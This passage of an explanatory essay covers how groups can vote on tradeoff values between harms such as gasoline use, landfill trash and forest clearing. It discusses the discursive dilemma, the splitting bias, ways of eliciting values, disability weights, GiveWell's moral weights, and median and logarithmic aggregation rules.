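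When quantities add up, the two procedures may be equally accurate. Claussen and Røisland found the same average loss under both when board members disagreed about the two shocks, which enter the interest rate formula additively. Attribute values also add up this way if everyone accepts the measured contributions. If voters disagree about contributions as well as weights, the disputed quantities are multiplied together, so the simulations are less relevant. When board members disagreed about how the economy works, the premise-based procedure usually did better, except when members were very overconfident in their estimates. But all these results concern errors around a true value, which may not exist for a pure value judgment.

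Taking the average instead of the median would remove the conflict in the gasoline example, since both procedures would then give 8/3. This works whenever the conclusion is a weighted sum of the premises and everyone agrees on the weights. However, people can move an average toward the result they want by exaggerating their answers.

Organizers could ask voters for both kinds of answers and publish both results. If most people agree on the total for different reasons, as in the habitat case, the direct vote is the better guide. If many people's direct answers don't match the sum of their own attribute values, they have probably forgotten an attribute or misjudged its size, and the organizers should show them the discrepancy and let them revise. The organizers should set the rule for choosing between the results before anyone sees the votes, so that they can't pick the number they prefer.

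### Steering the result through the list

Whoever decides how to break activities down has considerable power, because they can change the result without persuading anyone or miscounting a vote. In the 2015 example, an official who wants a low value for gasoline can have people vote on its two attributes, and one who wants a high value can have them vote on the gallon directly.

*Judgment aggregation* (Dietrich, 2006) describes a cabinet with three equal camps, two of which oppose more spending on education. One of the two thinks the country can't afford a deficit, but would support the spending if it could. The other thinks the country can afford a deficit, but that this is no reason to spend more on education. A minister who wants the spending can get it by having the cabinet vote only on whether the country can afford a deficit and whether, if it can, education spending should rise. Both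 votes pass with a two-thirds majority, and together they commit the cabinet to a policy that two thirds of it opposes.

Dietrich proves that complete protection against such rewording is possible only if one person dictates the result, the result ignores the votes, or the group sometimes accepts an incomplete or contradictory set of answers. More usefully, Dietrich suggests designating a set of logically independent premises, protecting the votes on those, and deriving everything else. This helps only after someone has chosen the premises, and Dietrich and List warn that for connected systems such as the climate or the economy, there may be no clear way to tell premises from conclusions.

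The list also affects how individuals answer. If a voter divides 100 points equally among warming, energy dependence and land use, warming gets 33. If the organizers replace warming with "rising seas" and "heat waves" and the voter again divides the points equally, those two together get 50. Decision analysts call this the splitting bias. Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, suggest that it occurs because people start from equal weights and then adjust too little. They built a statistical model to estimate the bias and correct for it.

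Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, tested whether instruction and training could prevent the bias in a real decision about regulating a lake and river system. Most of the students avoided it, but nearly all of the local residents showed it, and the total weight they gave an issue grew in proportion to the number of parts it had. This is worrying for a public vote, because residents resemble the intended voters much more than students do.

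Some of the older evidence is weaker than it looks, because an average can't reveal whether any individual is biased. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) show in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* that weights averaged over a large group tend toward equality. But Marttunen and colleagues found in their review that every experiment on splitting reported some difference between split and unsplit weights.

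Asking people to weigh the broad goals first and then divide each goal's weight among its attributes does not solve the problem. Marttunen and colleagues examined 61 real environmental and energy decisions, most of which used this method. In 71 percent of the sets of weights they could compare, attributes under the goal with the fewest attributes got more weight on average than those under the goal with the most. Some of this difference may reflect participants' true priorities, which nobody knows. Still, it is prudent to keep the number of attributes under each goal roughly equal, and to test two versions of the list on separate groups before the main vote.

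### Sending factual questions to measurement

Emissions can be measured directly, but some contributions are harder to classify. Conitzer and colleagues consider gasoline's contribution to energy dependence partly a matter of judgment, because people may disagree about what dependence means. An analyst can report how much fuel a country imports and from where, but not whether imports from a friendly neighbor count as dependence.

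The European Union's environmental footprint method shows how easily facts and values get mixed. It comes from life-cycle assessment, which adds up a product's environmental effects from raw material to disposal. According to the European Commission's *Development of a weighting approach for the Environmental Footprint*, the method covers 16 categories of impact, including climate change, acid rain and water use, which weights can combine into one score. The final weights are the average of three sets, two of them from panels, multiplied by a factor for robustness.

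To help produce the third set, an expert panel scored each impact from 1 to 100 on characteristics such as how far it spreads and how long it lasts. *PEF weighed and found wanting*, a critique on a consultancy's website, objects that natural science could investigate these questions better. This is true of spread and duration themselves, but how much worse a harm is because it lasts a century is a value judgment and should be a separate question.

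Conitzer and colleagues also consider testing the voting procedure by letting people vote on factual questions. If the procedure gets the right answer where one is known, we can have more confidence in it for borderline cases. The test helps catch confusing questions and careless voters. It is less informative about values, because a group can estimate emissions accurately and still give a minority's interests too little weight.

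### One value everywhere or several

An acre of Amazon rainforest and an acre of the Belgrade Forest near Istanbul probably differ in value. Organizers could treat clearing each as a separate activity, but Conitzer and colleagues warn that too many distinctions leave too few voters on each question. If organizers divide 1,000 voters evenly among 20 kinds of forest, only 50 people vote on each value. If opinions vary as much within each group as among all 1,000 voters, the random error is about 4.5 times (the square root of 20) what it would be if everyone voted on the same value.

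Using attributes avoids this problem. Suppose an acre of the Amazon counts for 10 units of wildlife and no recreation, and an acre of the city forest for 1 unit of wildlife and 20 of recreation. If all voters together value a unit of wildlife at 30 bags of trash and a unit of recreation at 5, the Amazon acre is worth 300 bags and the city acre 130. The forests get different values, but every voter helps set both.

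Countries may want different values for the same activity. This makes sense when the effects stay within the country, as with the noise of a landfill. But carbon dioxide warms the whole planet wherever it is emitted, so separate national values cause the same kind of waste as when the two agents each chose the wrong project. One country would pay heavily for cuts that another could make cheaply. National values should still waste less than having every firm and agency choose its own.

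People who only want personal guidance could use the median of their friends' votes, especially if they trust their friends' ethical judgment more than strangers'. This is harmless as advice on whether to drive or take the train. But it would be an unfair basis for taxes, since people with different friends would pay different amounts of tax on a gallon of gasoline.

At the other extreme, Cinelli, Bayazıt Subaşı and colleagues (2024), in *Weighting factors for LCA*, used an international survey to produce a single global set of weights for three broad categories of environmental damage. With so few categories, each question gets enough answers, but a company choosing between two kinds of packaging still needs estimates of how each kind affects those categories.

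### Who votes and with what weight

In practice, the weights often come from whoever the analysts invited. Among the 61 decisions that Marttunen and colleagues examined, stakeholders supplied the weights in 33, experts in 17 and policy makers in 3. In six others, the analysts derived the weights, for instance from public surveys. The number of stakeholders asked ranged from 1 to 314.

The choice of participants probably affected the results. Environmental goals received an average weight of 0.38, compared with 0.22 for economic goals. Marttunen and colleagues point out that many participants were especially concerned about the environment or social effects, and that few would have had to pay for the projects. The participants may have been right about the environment, but a group made up mostly of taxpayers would likely have given costs more weight. The analysts therefore made a decision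 about values when they chose whom to invite.

Experts have a strong claim to decide how much each activity contributes to each attribute, but a weaker one to decide what the attributes are worth. A toxicologist knows more than most people about what a chemical does to the liver, but has no special knowledge of how to weigh liver disease against lost jobs. Marttunen and colleagues mention a proposal to have experts handle the technical details and the public or stakeholders weigh the broad goals. But people who haven't seen the details may not understand what a broad goal such as "healthy ecosystems" includes.

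*A knapsack for collective decision-making* (Ge, Böttcher and colleagues, 2024) offers some theoretical support for giving certain groups extra weight. It models several groups choosing which public projects to fund. The groups found more of the projects with the highest expected long-term value when the procedure somewhat favored those better placed to assess the projects objectively. Because the model assumes that each project has a value to be discovered, it supports giving experts more weight on forecasts, but not on priorities.

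People who bear the harm have a different claim, based on what they stand to lose. Giving them more weight can change a median abruptly. Suppose 100 members of the general public consider a gallon as bad as one bag of trash, while 30 people who live beside the landfill consider a gallon only as bad as a quarter of a bag. If each resident's vote counts three times, the public still has the majority, 100 to 90, and the median is one bag. If it counts four times, the residents win 120 to 100, and the median falls to a quarter of a bag. The organizers would in effect choose the result when they chose the multiplier.

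Equal votes for the whole affected population are therefore a sensible default, with experts supplying the measurements. Compensation or a separate rule on where landfills may go can protect the residents better than extra votes. Equal votes leave out people who are not yet born, who will live with much of the carbon dioxide, and only other voters can take their interests into account. Organizers should also publish each group's median. In 30 of the 61 decisions, the analysts presented just one set of weights, so readers could not see whether the groups had disagreed.

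### Goods that people refuse to exchange

Some voters will object that no number of trash bags is as bad as losing an ancient forest, or that the comparison makes no sense. Philosophers who defend such views say some values are incommensurable. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz calls two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good.

One test for this is to make one option slightly worse. Suppose a voter thinks that clearing an acre of forest is neither better nor worse than using 150 gallons of gasoline. If the two were exactly equally bad, using 151 gallons would be worse than clearing the acre. But many people would be just as undecided about 151 gallons, or even 200. If so, no number in that range is their exact tradeoff rate.

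Raz also argues that refusing certain exchanges is part of what it means to value something. People may be indignant if a stranger offers them money to leave their spouse for a month, yet accept a job that keeps them away just as long. Elizabeth Anderson extends this concern to public policy in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993). She argues that people value different goods in different ways. Someone may value gasoline for its use but regard a wilderness with awe, and pricing both on a common scale treats both as things to be used.

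The usual reply is that every choice implies a tradeoff rate, even if officials say the values can't be measured on a common scale. Keeping the rate unpublished doesn't protect any forest, and it makes inconsistent decisions harder to notice.

This reply shows that a government can't avoid trading forests against fuel, but not that a true rate exists. Someone who chooses between incommensurable options may choose differently next time without having made a mistake. The voter who is undecided between 150 and 200 gallons may be in this position, or may simply be unsure, in which case more information would help. The group doesn't have to settle which is true before it sets a tradeoff value. It can adopt 170 gallons the way a country adopts a voting age of 18, as a reasonable number in a range where no exact figure is correct. Anderson's objection remains, because a convention can still encourage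 people to think of forests as something to be bought. Practitioners of life-cycle assessment show some of this caution. Dias (2024) notes that weighting is optional in their field and should not be used if the analysis is meant to inform the public.

Another option is to treat some goods as fixed limits. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick describes rights as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do to pursue a goal, rather than as goals to be balanced against others. A city could prohibit clearing its last old forest and use tradeoff values for everything else. The air quality provisions of the Clean Air Act work partly like this, because they rule out a formal comparison of benefits and costs.

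Limits also imply a tradeoff rate, unless they are set without regard to cost. If a city caps its trash at 1,000 bags a day, and avoiding the last bag costs as much as saving 10 gallons of gasoline, the cap treats a bag as at least as bad as 10 gallons. If the cost later rises to 100 gallons' worth, the implied rate rises tenfold even though nobody has changed their mind. Absolute limits also work badly for risk. Almost any road or factory has some small chance of killing someone, so a rule against all such risks would forbid nearly everything.

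Fixed limits therefore work best for a few clearly defined acts, and the voters can help decide which ones. A ballot could let people answer that no amount of trash is as bad as clearing an acre of old forest. To find the median, the group would count this answer as larger than any number. If five voters answer 10, 50, 200, "no amount" and "no amount", the median is 200 bags. If one more of the five had answered "no amount", that would be the median, and the group would have a good reason to set a fixed limit on clearing old forest.

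## Asking people for their numbers

Once the organizers know what to compare and who votes, they have to ask people for tradeoff values. The form of the question can change the answers by a factor of two or more. Four formats are common: a respondent can state a ratio, divide 100 points among the activities, choose between bundles from which an analyst infers a ratio, or give a range.

### Stated ratios and divided points

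The direct question is "How many bags of landfill trash are as bad as one gallon of gasoline?" A single answer gives the group the number it needs, but the respondent has to picture both harms and compare them numerically, which few people have done before. Asking this way also assumes that the ratio doesn't depend on the quantities in the question.

Surveys that ask how much people would pay to avoid a harm use the same format, with money as one of the two goods, and they show how this assumption fails. *Research on Moral Weights* (2019), by the charity-recommending nonprofit GiveWell, describes a pilot survey in Kenya that asked people what they would pay for an imaginary vaccine. When the vaccine was made 30 times as effective, people offered only about twice as much. Their answers therefore implied a value per death prevented that was about 15 times as high for the weaker vaccine as for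 the stronger one.

Dividing 100 points requires the respondent to consider the whole list at once. The resulting ratios are always consistent, even when the respondent is confused, so the analyst can't use consistency to detect confusion. Besides the splitting bias, the ratios also depend on the amounts the ballot describes. Suppose a respondent gives 60 points to cutting gasoline and 40 to cutting trash. If the ballot describes cuts of 1,000 gallons and 1,000 bags, these points imply that a gallon is as bad as 1.5 bags. If it describes 10 million gallons and 40 million bags, the same points imply 6 bags. When respondents ignore the amounts, the organizers determine the result by choosing them. Whole points also can't express a ratio above 99, so nobody could say that clearing an acre of forest is as bad as 300 bags.

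### Ratios inferred from choices

Choosing between two bundles is easier, because the respondent only has to say which is better. In one question from GiveWell's survey, program A saves the lives of 6 young children and gives $1,000 to each of 5 families, while program B saves 5 children and gives $1,000 to each of 10 families. Someone who picks A values saving a child's life at least as much as five of these cash transfers.

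A series of such choices narrows the range. Suppose a respondent would rather cut 10 gallons of gasoline than 10 or even 20 bags of trash, but would rather cut 30 bags than 10 gallons. This person's tradeoff value is between 2 and 3 bags per gallon.

Analysts usually pool everyone's choices in a logit model, which assumes that people share one tradeoff value and that their choices vary randomly around it. If α is the weight of a gallon and β the weight of a bag, the share of people who prefer cutting g gallons to cutting b bags is 1/(1 + e^−(αg − βb)). Suppose 73 percent would rather cut 10 gallons than 10 bags, and 50 percent would rather cut 10 gallons than 20 bags. In the model, αg − βb is about 1 when the share is 73 percent and 0 when it is 50 percent, so 10α − 10β = 1 and 10α − 20β = 0. This gives α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, and the tradeoff value is α/β, or 2 bags per gallon. The model predicts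 that 27 percent would rather cut 10 gallons than 30 bags, which the analyst can check.

The model works badly when some people refuse to trade. If 40 percent of respondents always choose gasoline and the rest answer as above, the shares choosing gasoline become 84, 70 and 56 percent, and the fitted value rises to about 3.3 bags, even though everyone willing to trade still has a value of 2 bags.

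*Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods* (Redfern, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the full survey of 1,820 people living in poverty in Kenya and Ghana. About 38 percent always chose the program that saved one more child, even when the alternative was 10,000 cash transfers of $1,000 each. The model-based estimate of the value of a child's life was 91 transfers, with a standard error of 44. The estimate for Kenya alone was 14.5. The estimate for Ghana was 201, but its standard error of 1,352 makes it too imprecise to be useful.

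A median works better, with refusals ranked above every number. It would be a number in Kenya, where 24 percent refused, but "no amount" in Ghana, where 52 percent did. Ghana's median would clearly reflect what people think, but a health ministry could not follow it literally, because it would have to spend its whole budget on saving children as long as more money could save another one.

Organizers can save time by choosing each question based on the previous answers, but mistakes then do more harm. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) concludes that the benefit depends on how variable people's answers are. If each answer has a 14 percent chance of being a mistake, someone who answers five questions has a 53 percent chance of making at least one, and an early mistake can direct all the later questions to the wrong range.

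### Intervals

Many people would rather say "between 2 and 5 bags" than name one number. An interval also suits voters who have no exact rate, such as the one who was undecided between 150 and 200 gallons for an acre of forest. The format works only if everyone means the same thing by the two ends. One voter may include every value that isn't absurd, and another only a few best guesses. The ballot should therefore define the ends, for instance as the lowest and highest values the voter would accept as a basis for policy.

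Farfel and Conitzer (2011) combine intervals by taking the median of the lower ends and the median of the upper ends. Miller's *The Limits of Tolerance* (2026) gives an example with three votes: 1 to 6, 2 to 3, and 4 to 5. The median lower end is 2 and the median upper end is 5, so the group's interval is 2 to 5. Voting on each value separately would leave a gap, because two of the three voters accept 2.5 and two accept 4.5, but only one accepts 3.5.

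Miller studies a broader family called endpoint rules. An endpoint rule sets the group's range from the p-th lowest lower end to the q-th highest upper end. Both p and q are fixed in advance, and their sum is at most one more than the number of voters. With p = q = 1, the group accepts everything that any voter accepts, here 1 to 6. With three voters, p = q = 2 is the median rule.

Miller proves that endpoint rules are the only ones that meet four conditions. The rule treats voters equally. If every voter's new interval contains their old one, the group's new interval also contains its old one. Small changes in the votes cause only small changes in the result. The result depends only on the order of the values, not on the distances between them. If the rule must also treat high and low values alike, p must equal q. This symmetry matters for tradeoff values because switching from bags per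 gallon to gallons per bag reverses their order. In gallons per bag, the three votes are 1/6 to 1, 1/3 to 1/2, and 1/5 to 1/4. The median endpoints are 1/5 and 1/2, equivalent to 2 to 5 bags per gallon.

*Strategy-proof interval aggregation* (Yu, 2026) gives another reason to use the median rule. Suppose voters like an interval less as its ends move away from those of their own ideal interval. With an odd number of voters, the median rule is the only rule that treats voters equally, gives nobody a reason to misreport, and never picks an interval if another would be better for some voters and worse for none. With an even number, no rule does all three. This is a minor problem in a large vote, where the two middle answers are usually close together.

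Setting a tax requires a single number. The midpoint of 2 to 5 bags per gallon is 3.5, but the same range expressed in gallons per bag is 0.2 to 0.5, and its midpoint of 0.35 equals 2.86 bags per gallon. The geometric mean, √(2 × 5) or about 3.16 bags per gallon, represents the same tradeoff whichever unit is used, so it is the better choice.

### Disability weights

The largest survey of this kind was done for the Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates how much health the world loses to each disease and injury. The study gives every condition a disability weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as death). A weight of 0.2 means five years with the condition count as much as one year of life lost, so the weights are tradeoff values between illness and death.

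A small group of health professionals set the original weights in the 1990s. For the 2010 edition, Salomon, Vos and colleagues surveyed 30,230 members of the public (*Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*, 2012). Household surveys in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States reached 13,902 of them, and the other 16,328 answered online. Respondents read short descriptions of two people's health and said who was healthier. The surveys covered 220 conditions and produced 379,492 comparisons.

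A statistical model turned the comparisons into distances. If people split evenly over which of two conditions is healthier, the model gives both the same severity. If 69 percent agree, it places them half a standard deviation apart, and if 84 percent agree, a full standard deviation. This assumes that people disagree more when two conditions are closer in severity. But people can also agree about a small difference. For example, nearly everyone would say that someone who has lost one finger is healthier than someone who has lost two. Comparing each condition with many others reduces this problem, but it would be serious in a survey with only a few activities.

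The comparisons don't show how far any condition is from death, so one version of the online survey asked people to compare programs that save lives with programs that prevent illness, for 30 of the conditions. The resulting exchange rate between illness and death matters most for choosing between treatments and life-saving programs, but it has the weakest evidence. It depends on an online sample in which 93 percent had higher education. *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* (Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues, 2015) added 30,660 respondents from Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. A separate analysis suggested that the new answers about life-saving programs were not valid, so the 2013 weights reused the earlier answers. A later Dutch survey, *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands*, took its exchange rate between illness and death from the 2013 weights.

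In the 2010 results, the weights ranged from 0.003 for the long-term effects of treated fractures to 0.76 for acute schizophrenia. Each survey's results correlated at 0.9 or higher with the pooled results, except in Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75. Salomon, Vos and colleagues take this as strong evidence that people in different cultures judge health in similar ways. The correlations do show that people rank conditions similarly, but the ratios between their weights can still differ widely. *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?* repeated the survey with 37,318 people in Japan. The results correlated highly with the 2013 weights, yet 55 of the 226 comparable weights differed by more than a factor of two.

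The wording of the descriptions also had a large effect on the weights. The 2013 description of complete hearing loss added that deafness can make it hard to communicate and relate to other people, and the weight rose from 0.033 in 2010 to 0.215. A year of life lost counts as much as about 30 years of deafness under the old weight, but fewer than 5 under the new one. Mentioning incontinence raised the weight for a treated spinal injury below the neck from 0.047 to 0.296. The new descriptions are probably better, because hearing people may not think of the isolation unless someone mentions it. But many deaf people might say the new wording exaggerates it, and the survey can't show who is right.

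### GiveWell's moral weights

GiveWell compares charities by giving each outcome a "moral weight", where 1 is the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year. It used to set these weights at the median of its employees' answers. Because employees knew little about the lives of the people the programs served, GiveWell paid the research organization IDinsight to run the survey in Kenya and Ghana. Besides the choice questions, the interviewers asked how much people would pay for a medicine or vaccine that lowered their own or their child's risk of dying. The table shows GiveWell's weights before and after the survey, and the weights implied by each question format.

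| Source of the weights | Preventing the death of a child under five | Preventing the death of someone older |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell, August 2019 | 47 | 85 |
| Survey, payment questions | 143 | 118 |
| Survey, choice questions | 318 | 167 |
| GiveWell, after the survey | 100 | 100 |
| GiveWell, 2025 | 84 for a newborn, 127 at ages one to four | 134 at ages five to nine, falling to 12 above 80 |

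The same people valued a young child's life more than twice as highly when they chose between programs as when they said what they would pay. Poor people can't offer much money, however much they value their children's lives. Choosing between programs avoids this problem, but it may distort answers if respondents worry that choosing cash will make them look callous.

GiveWell settled on 100, above its old weights and below the survey's results. To vary the weight by age, it based 60 percent on a survey of about 70 of its largest donors, 10 percent on the answers of one employee who was near the staff median, and 30 percent on the years of life lost, partly as a stand-in for the Kenya and Ghana survey. The donors' views on age therefore counted for much more than those of the people the programs serve. GiveWell (2025) calls its approach unsatisfactory and says it lacks a clear rationale.

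The numbers affect which programs get funded. GiveWell estimates that doubling the weight on consumption would raise the value of a typical income-increasing program from 6 to 12 times that of cash transfers, and the value of a life-saving program from 10 to 12 times, making the two equal. The choice between them therefore depends on a number that differs by more than a factor of two between the two survey formats.

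### How stable the answers are

People sometimes change their answers when they hear the same question again. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants which of two patients should get a kidney. The two studies had 30 and 82 participants, who answered in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs came up repeatedly, with the patients and their features in a different order. In the second study, participants departed from their usual choice at most 1 percent of the time on pairs where nearly everyone agreed. On controversial pairs, they did so 10 to 18 percent of the time across both studies. Their answers were less stable on pairs they found difficult and took longer to answer.

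In the disability surveys, 7,810 people saw the same pair as their first and fifteenth question, and 71 percent gave the same answer both times, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. In Kenya and Ghana, 92 percent repeated their choice between lives and cash, and 85 percent repeated their choice between age groups. People change their minds less when the options are far apart, so these figures don't show that one survey was better than another.

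Random changes in people's answers distort a group's result less than an individual's. Suppose 70 percent of voters really prefer cutting gasoline, and everyone gives the opposite answer 14 percent of the time. The observed share would be 64 percent, which is too low but still a majority. Effects that push everyone in the same direction are worse, because they don't cancel out, however many people vote.

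The order of the questions can affect people's answers. Redfern and colleagues asked people to put a dollar value on two reductions in the risk of dying, 5 in 1,000 and 10 in 1,000, presented in random order. People who saw the smaller reduction first offered an average of $452 for it, while those who saw the larger one first offered $668 for that, only 48 percent more for twice the benefit. When everyone's answers to both questions were included, the average offers were $393 and $754, nearly in proportion to the benefit. People apparently used their first answer as a reference point for the second. So even when a respondent's answers are proportional, the first may be little better than a guess.

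Many respondents also struggled with the numbers. Only about 34 percent correctly said that a 1 in 100 risk of death is larger than a 2 in 1,000 risk. But confusion does not explain all of the answers. In 2025 IDinsight ran pilots in Kenya and India in which interviewers had people explain the questions back to them, gave them time to think, and tried methods meant to reward honest answers. *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports that none of this made preferences more consistent than in 2019, and that about a quarter of the Kenyan respondents still said no number of cash transfers could outweigh a child's life. Nearly everyone refused to trade when the choice was between cash and a young woman's access to family planning.

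IDinsight concludes that the 2019 payment questions are still the best way to compare lives with income. The questions produce a number for almost everyone, but those numbers barely changed when the benefit changed thirtyfold. For a public vote, it is probably better to use choice questions, accept "no amount" as an answer, and take the median.

### Checks on the data

The simplest consistency check is to repeat a question near the end of the survey with the two options swapped. For stated ratios, the analyst divides the larger answer by the smaller, so a voter who says 2 bags the first time and 3 the second is off by a factor of 1.5. If most voters are off by much more than that, the organizers should rewrite the question before collecting more votes.

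Asking a voter to compare each pair among three activities, which form a triangle, tests whether the voter's values are consistent. Suppose a voter counts an acre of forest as 150 gallons and a gallon as 2 bags, but an acre as 500 bags instead of 300. Random error could easily explain this gap of 500/300, or about 1.67. A repeated question combines the errors of two answers, and a triangle combines the errors of three. If the errors are independent, the typical gap in logarithms is therefore √(3/2), or about 1.22, times as large for a triangle. A voter who is typically off by a factor of 1.5 on repeated questions should be off by about 1.5^1.22, or 1.64, on triangles. Much larger gaps suggest that the voter is thinking about different effects in different comparisons, such as wildlife in one and climate in another. Twenty activities form 1,140 triangles, so each voter should get only a few.

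The organizers can check for unit effects by asking a random half of the voters for bags per gallon and the other half for gallons per bag. If the first group's median is 2, the second group's should be about 0.5. If it is 1, the wording has changed the value by a factor of two, perhaps because people prefer whole numbers. The organizers can then convert all the answers to the same unit and take the median of the whole group, so that neither wording decides the result alone. They can also test sensitivity to quantity by asking one random group about 10 gallons and another about 1,000.

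Researchers often drop respondents who fail such checks. Redfern and colleagues left 37 percent of respondents out of their main payment estimates because those respondents had trouble with small probabilities. This excluded 46 percent of the Kenyans but only 28 percent of the Ghanaians, even though far more of the Kenyans could read and write. Dropping voters this way would take away their say because of a badly explained question. It would be fairer to show voters where their answers conflict, let them revise, and count every final ballot, while also publishing the median for those who passed the checks.

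## Combining the answers into one consistent set

The medians of voters' answers can be inconsistent even when each voter is consistent. Conitzer and colleagues show this with three voters who compare clearing an acre of forest, using a gallon of gasoline and creating a bag of trash. In the table, "gallons per acre" means the number of gallons a voter considers as bad as clearing one acre, and the other columns work the same way.

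| Voter | Gallons per acre | Bags per gallon | Bags per acre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| 2 | 300 | 1 | 300 |
| 3 | 200 | 3 | 600 |
| Median | 200 | 2 | 300 |

Each voter's first two numbers multiply to the third, but the medians don't, because 200 gallons at 2 bags per gallon make 400 bags and the third median is 300. The group has to replace at least one median to get a consistent set.

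### Why the medians clash

The medians are inconsistent because a different voter is in the middle on each pair. Voter 3 has the middle value for gallons per acre, voter 1 for bags per gallon and voter 2 for bags per acre. The bottom row therefore mixes numbers from three people who disagree, much as in the discursive dilemma. A larger electorate doesn't necessarily fix this. If 1,000 people shared each voter's opinions, the medians would be the same.

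As with votes on attributes, there is no clash if the same voter is in the middle on every pair. Dietrich and List show that this is guaranteed for an odd number of voters if the voters can be lined up so that, on each pair, the values either never fall or never rise along the line. For example, suppose three voters give gallons per acre, bags per gallon and bags per acre as (100, 4, 400), (200, 3, 600) and (300, 2.5, 750). Gallons per acre and bags per acre rise from one voter to the next, bags per gallon fall, and the medians are the second voter's numbers. The condition has to allow falling values because a rate that rises in bags per gallon falls in gallons per bag. In the example with the clash, each voter is in the middle on a different pair, so no such line exists.

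The condition also holds if everyone agrees on one of the three rates. If all voters accept 2 bags per gallon, each voter's bags per acre are twice their gallons per acre, so the median bags per acre is also twice the median gallons per acre. This fits a result that Claussen and Røisland derived for central bank boards. When the decision rises or falls steadily with each premise, majority votes can clash only if members disagree on at least two premises. Settling some rates by measurement therefore makes clashes less likely.

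Voters with moderate views also make the medians more consistent. If two more people voted (190, 2.1, 399) and (210, 1.9, 399), the medians would be 200, 2 and 399, which is almost consistent. The paradox is most serious when voters form a few blocs with very different priorities and hardly anyone is in between.

Organizers can't know in advance whether this will happen, so they need a rule that always gives a consistent result. Dietrich and List's impossibility theorem implies that any such rule must lack some other desirable property. The distance-based rules below don't treat pairs independently, so votes on one pair can affect the result for another. For example, adding forest to a ballot on gasoline and trash can change the number of bags per gallon, even if nobody has changed their mind about how gasoline and trash compare.

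### Adding up the disagreement

Conitzer and colleagues look for the consistent set of values that departs least from the votes, using what they call a distance-based rule. The rule measures the disagreement between a proposed value t and a vote v on the same pair as |g(t) − g(v)|, where g is a function that always rises or always falls. A proposed set's score is the sum of these disagreements over all voters and all pairs, and the consistent set with the lowest score wins.

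With only two activities and an odd number of voters, every distance-based rule picks the median. Moving away from the median increases the distance to more than half of the voters and can reduce it only for the rest, so the total distance goes up.

The simplest version is the linear rule, which sets g(x) = x and so adds up the plain differences. In the example it picks 200 gallons per acre, 1.5 bags per gallon and 300 bags per acre, or (200, 1.5, 300). The disagreement is 100 + 100 + 0 = 200 on the first pair, 0.5 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.5 on the second, and 100 + 0 + 300 = 400 on the third, for a score of 602.5. The alternatives (150, 2, 300) and (200, 2, 400) score 652 and 702. The linear rule keeps the medians on the two forest pairs, where the numbers are large, and changes the bags per gallon because half a bag adds little to the score.

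This is a serious flaw, because the size of the numbers depends on the units. Suppose the ballot measures forest in ten-thousandths of an acre. The votes on gasoline become 0.01, 0.03 and 0.02 gallons, and the votes on trash become 0.02, 0.03 and 0.06 bags. Differences on the forest pairs then hardly count, so the linear rule keeps the median of 2 bags per gallon and picks 0.015 gallons and 0.03 bags. In acres, that is (150, 2, 300). The value of a gallon of gasoline has risen from 1.5 bags to 2 because forest was measured in smaller units. In this example, the result switches at a unit of a hundredth of an acre.

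Writing the rates the other way round also changes the result. If voters give acres per gallon and acres per bag, the linear rule produces the equivalent of (200, 2, 400). The same three opinions have now led to three different results, so an official who could guess the votes could choose among those results by designing the ballot.

### The logarithmic rule

Conitzer and colleagues recommend using logarithms instead. The logarithmic rule picks the consistent values t that minimize

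Σ |ln t(a,b) − ln tᵢ(a,b)|,

where tᵢ(a,b) is voter i's value for the pair and the sum runs over all voters and all pairs.

The difference between the logarithms of two numbers is the logarithm of the numbers' ratio, so the rule measures disagreement by ratio. A group value of 200 is as far from a vote of 100 as a group value of 2 is from a vote of 1. Changing the unit of forest multiplies the vote and the group value by the same number, which leaves their ratio unchanged. Switching from bags per gallon to gallons per bag inverts the ratio, which changes only the sign of its logarithm, and the sign doesn't affect the rule. The result therefore doesn't depend on the units or on the direction of the questions.

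In the example, however, the logarithmic rule does not give a single answer. The score of (150, 2, 300) works out as follows:

- On gallons per acre, 150 differs from the votes by factors of 1.5, 2 and 4/3, so the disagreement is ln(1.5 × 2 × 4/3) = ln 4.
- On bags per gallon, 2 differs from the votes by factors of 1, 2 and 1.5, which gives ln 3.
- On bags per acre, 300 differs from the votes by factors of 1.5, 1 and 2, which also gives ln 3.

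The total is ln 36, or about 3.58. The sets (200, 1.5, 300) and (200, 2, 400) have the same score, but the ln 4 is on a different pair.

They tie because closing the gap adds the same amount to the disagreement score whichever pair is changed. At the three medians, the score would be ln 3 on each pair, or ln 27 in total. But the medians for gallons per acre and bags per gallon multiply to 400 bags per acre, while the median for bags per acre is 300, so they are inconsistent by a factor of 4/3. The group can close this gap by lowering gallons per acre, lowering bags per gallon, raising bags per acre, or any mixture of these. Each change moves the value away from two voters and toward one, so the score rises by the logarithm of the factor by which the value changes. Every way of dividing up the gap therefore scores ln 27 + ln(4/3) = ln 36. Dividing it equally gives about (181.7, 1.82, 330.2),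 which matches none of the medians.

Adopting one voter's whole ballot would also be consistent, but it would be a worse compromise. Each of the three ballots scores ln 81, or about 4.39.

Ties are less common in larger and more varied electorates. With an odd number of voters and no identical votes, moving a value away from its median at first raises the score as fast as it would for a single voter. The score rises three times as fast once the value passes the next vote, then five times as fast after the one beyond that, and so on. The logarithmic rule therefore mostly corrects values with few votes close to the median, and barely changes those that many people agree on. In the example, no correction is large enough to pass another vote, so correcting one pair scores no better than correcting another.

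### The two theorems

Conitzer and colleagues prove two theorems in support of the logarithmic rule. The first shows that distance-based rules are the only ones that satisfy three conditions:

- **Separate voters.** The score is a sum of one score for each voter, calculated in the same way for everyone. This rules out giving a vote less weight because it is far from the others.
- **Separate pairs.** Each voter's score is a sum of one score for each pair, again calculated in the same way for all of them. This rules out giving some pairs more weight.
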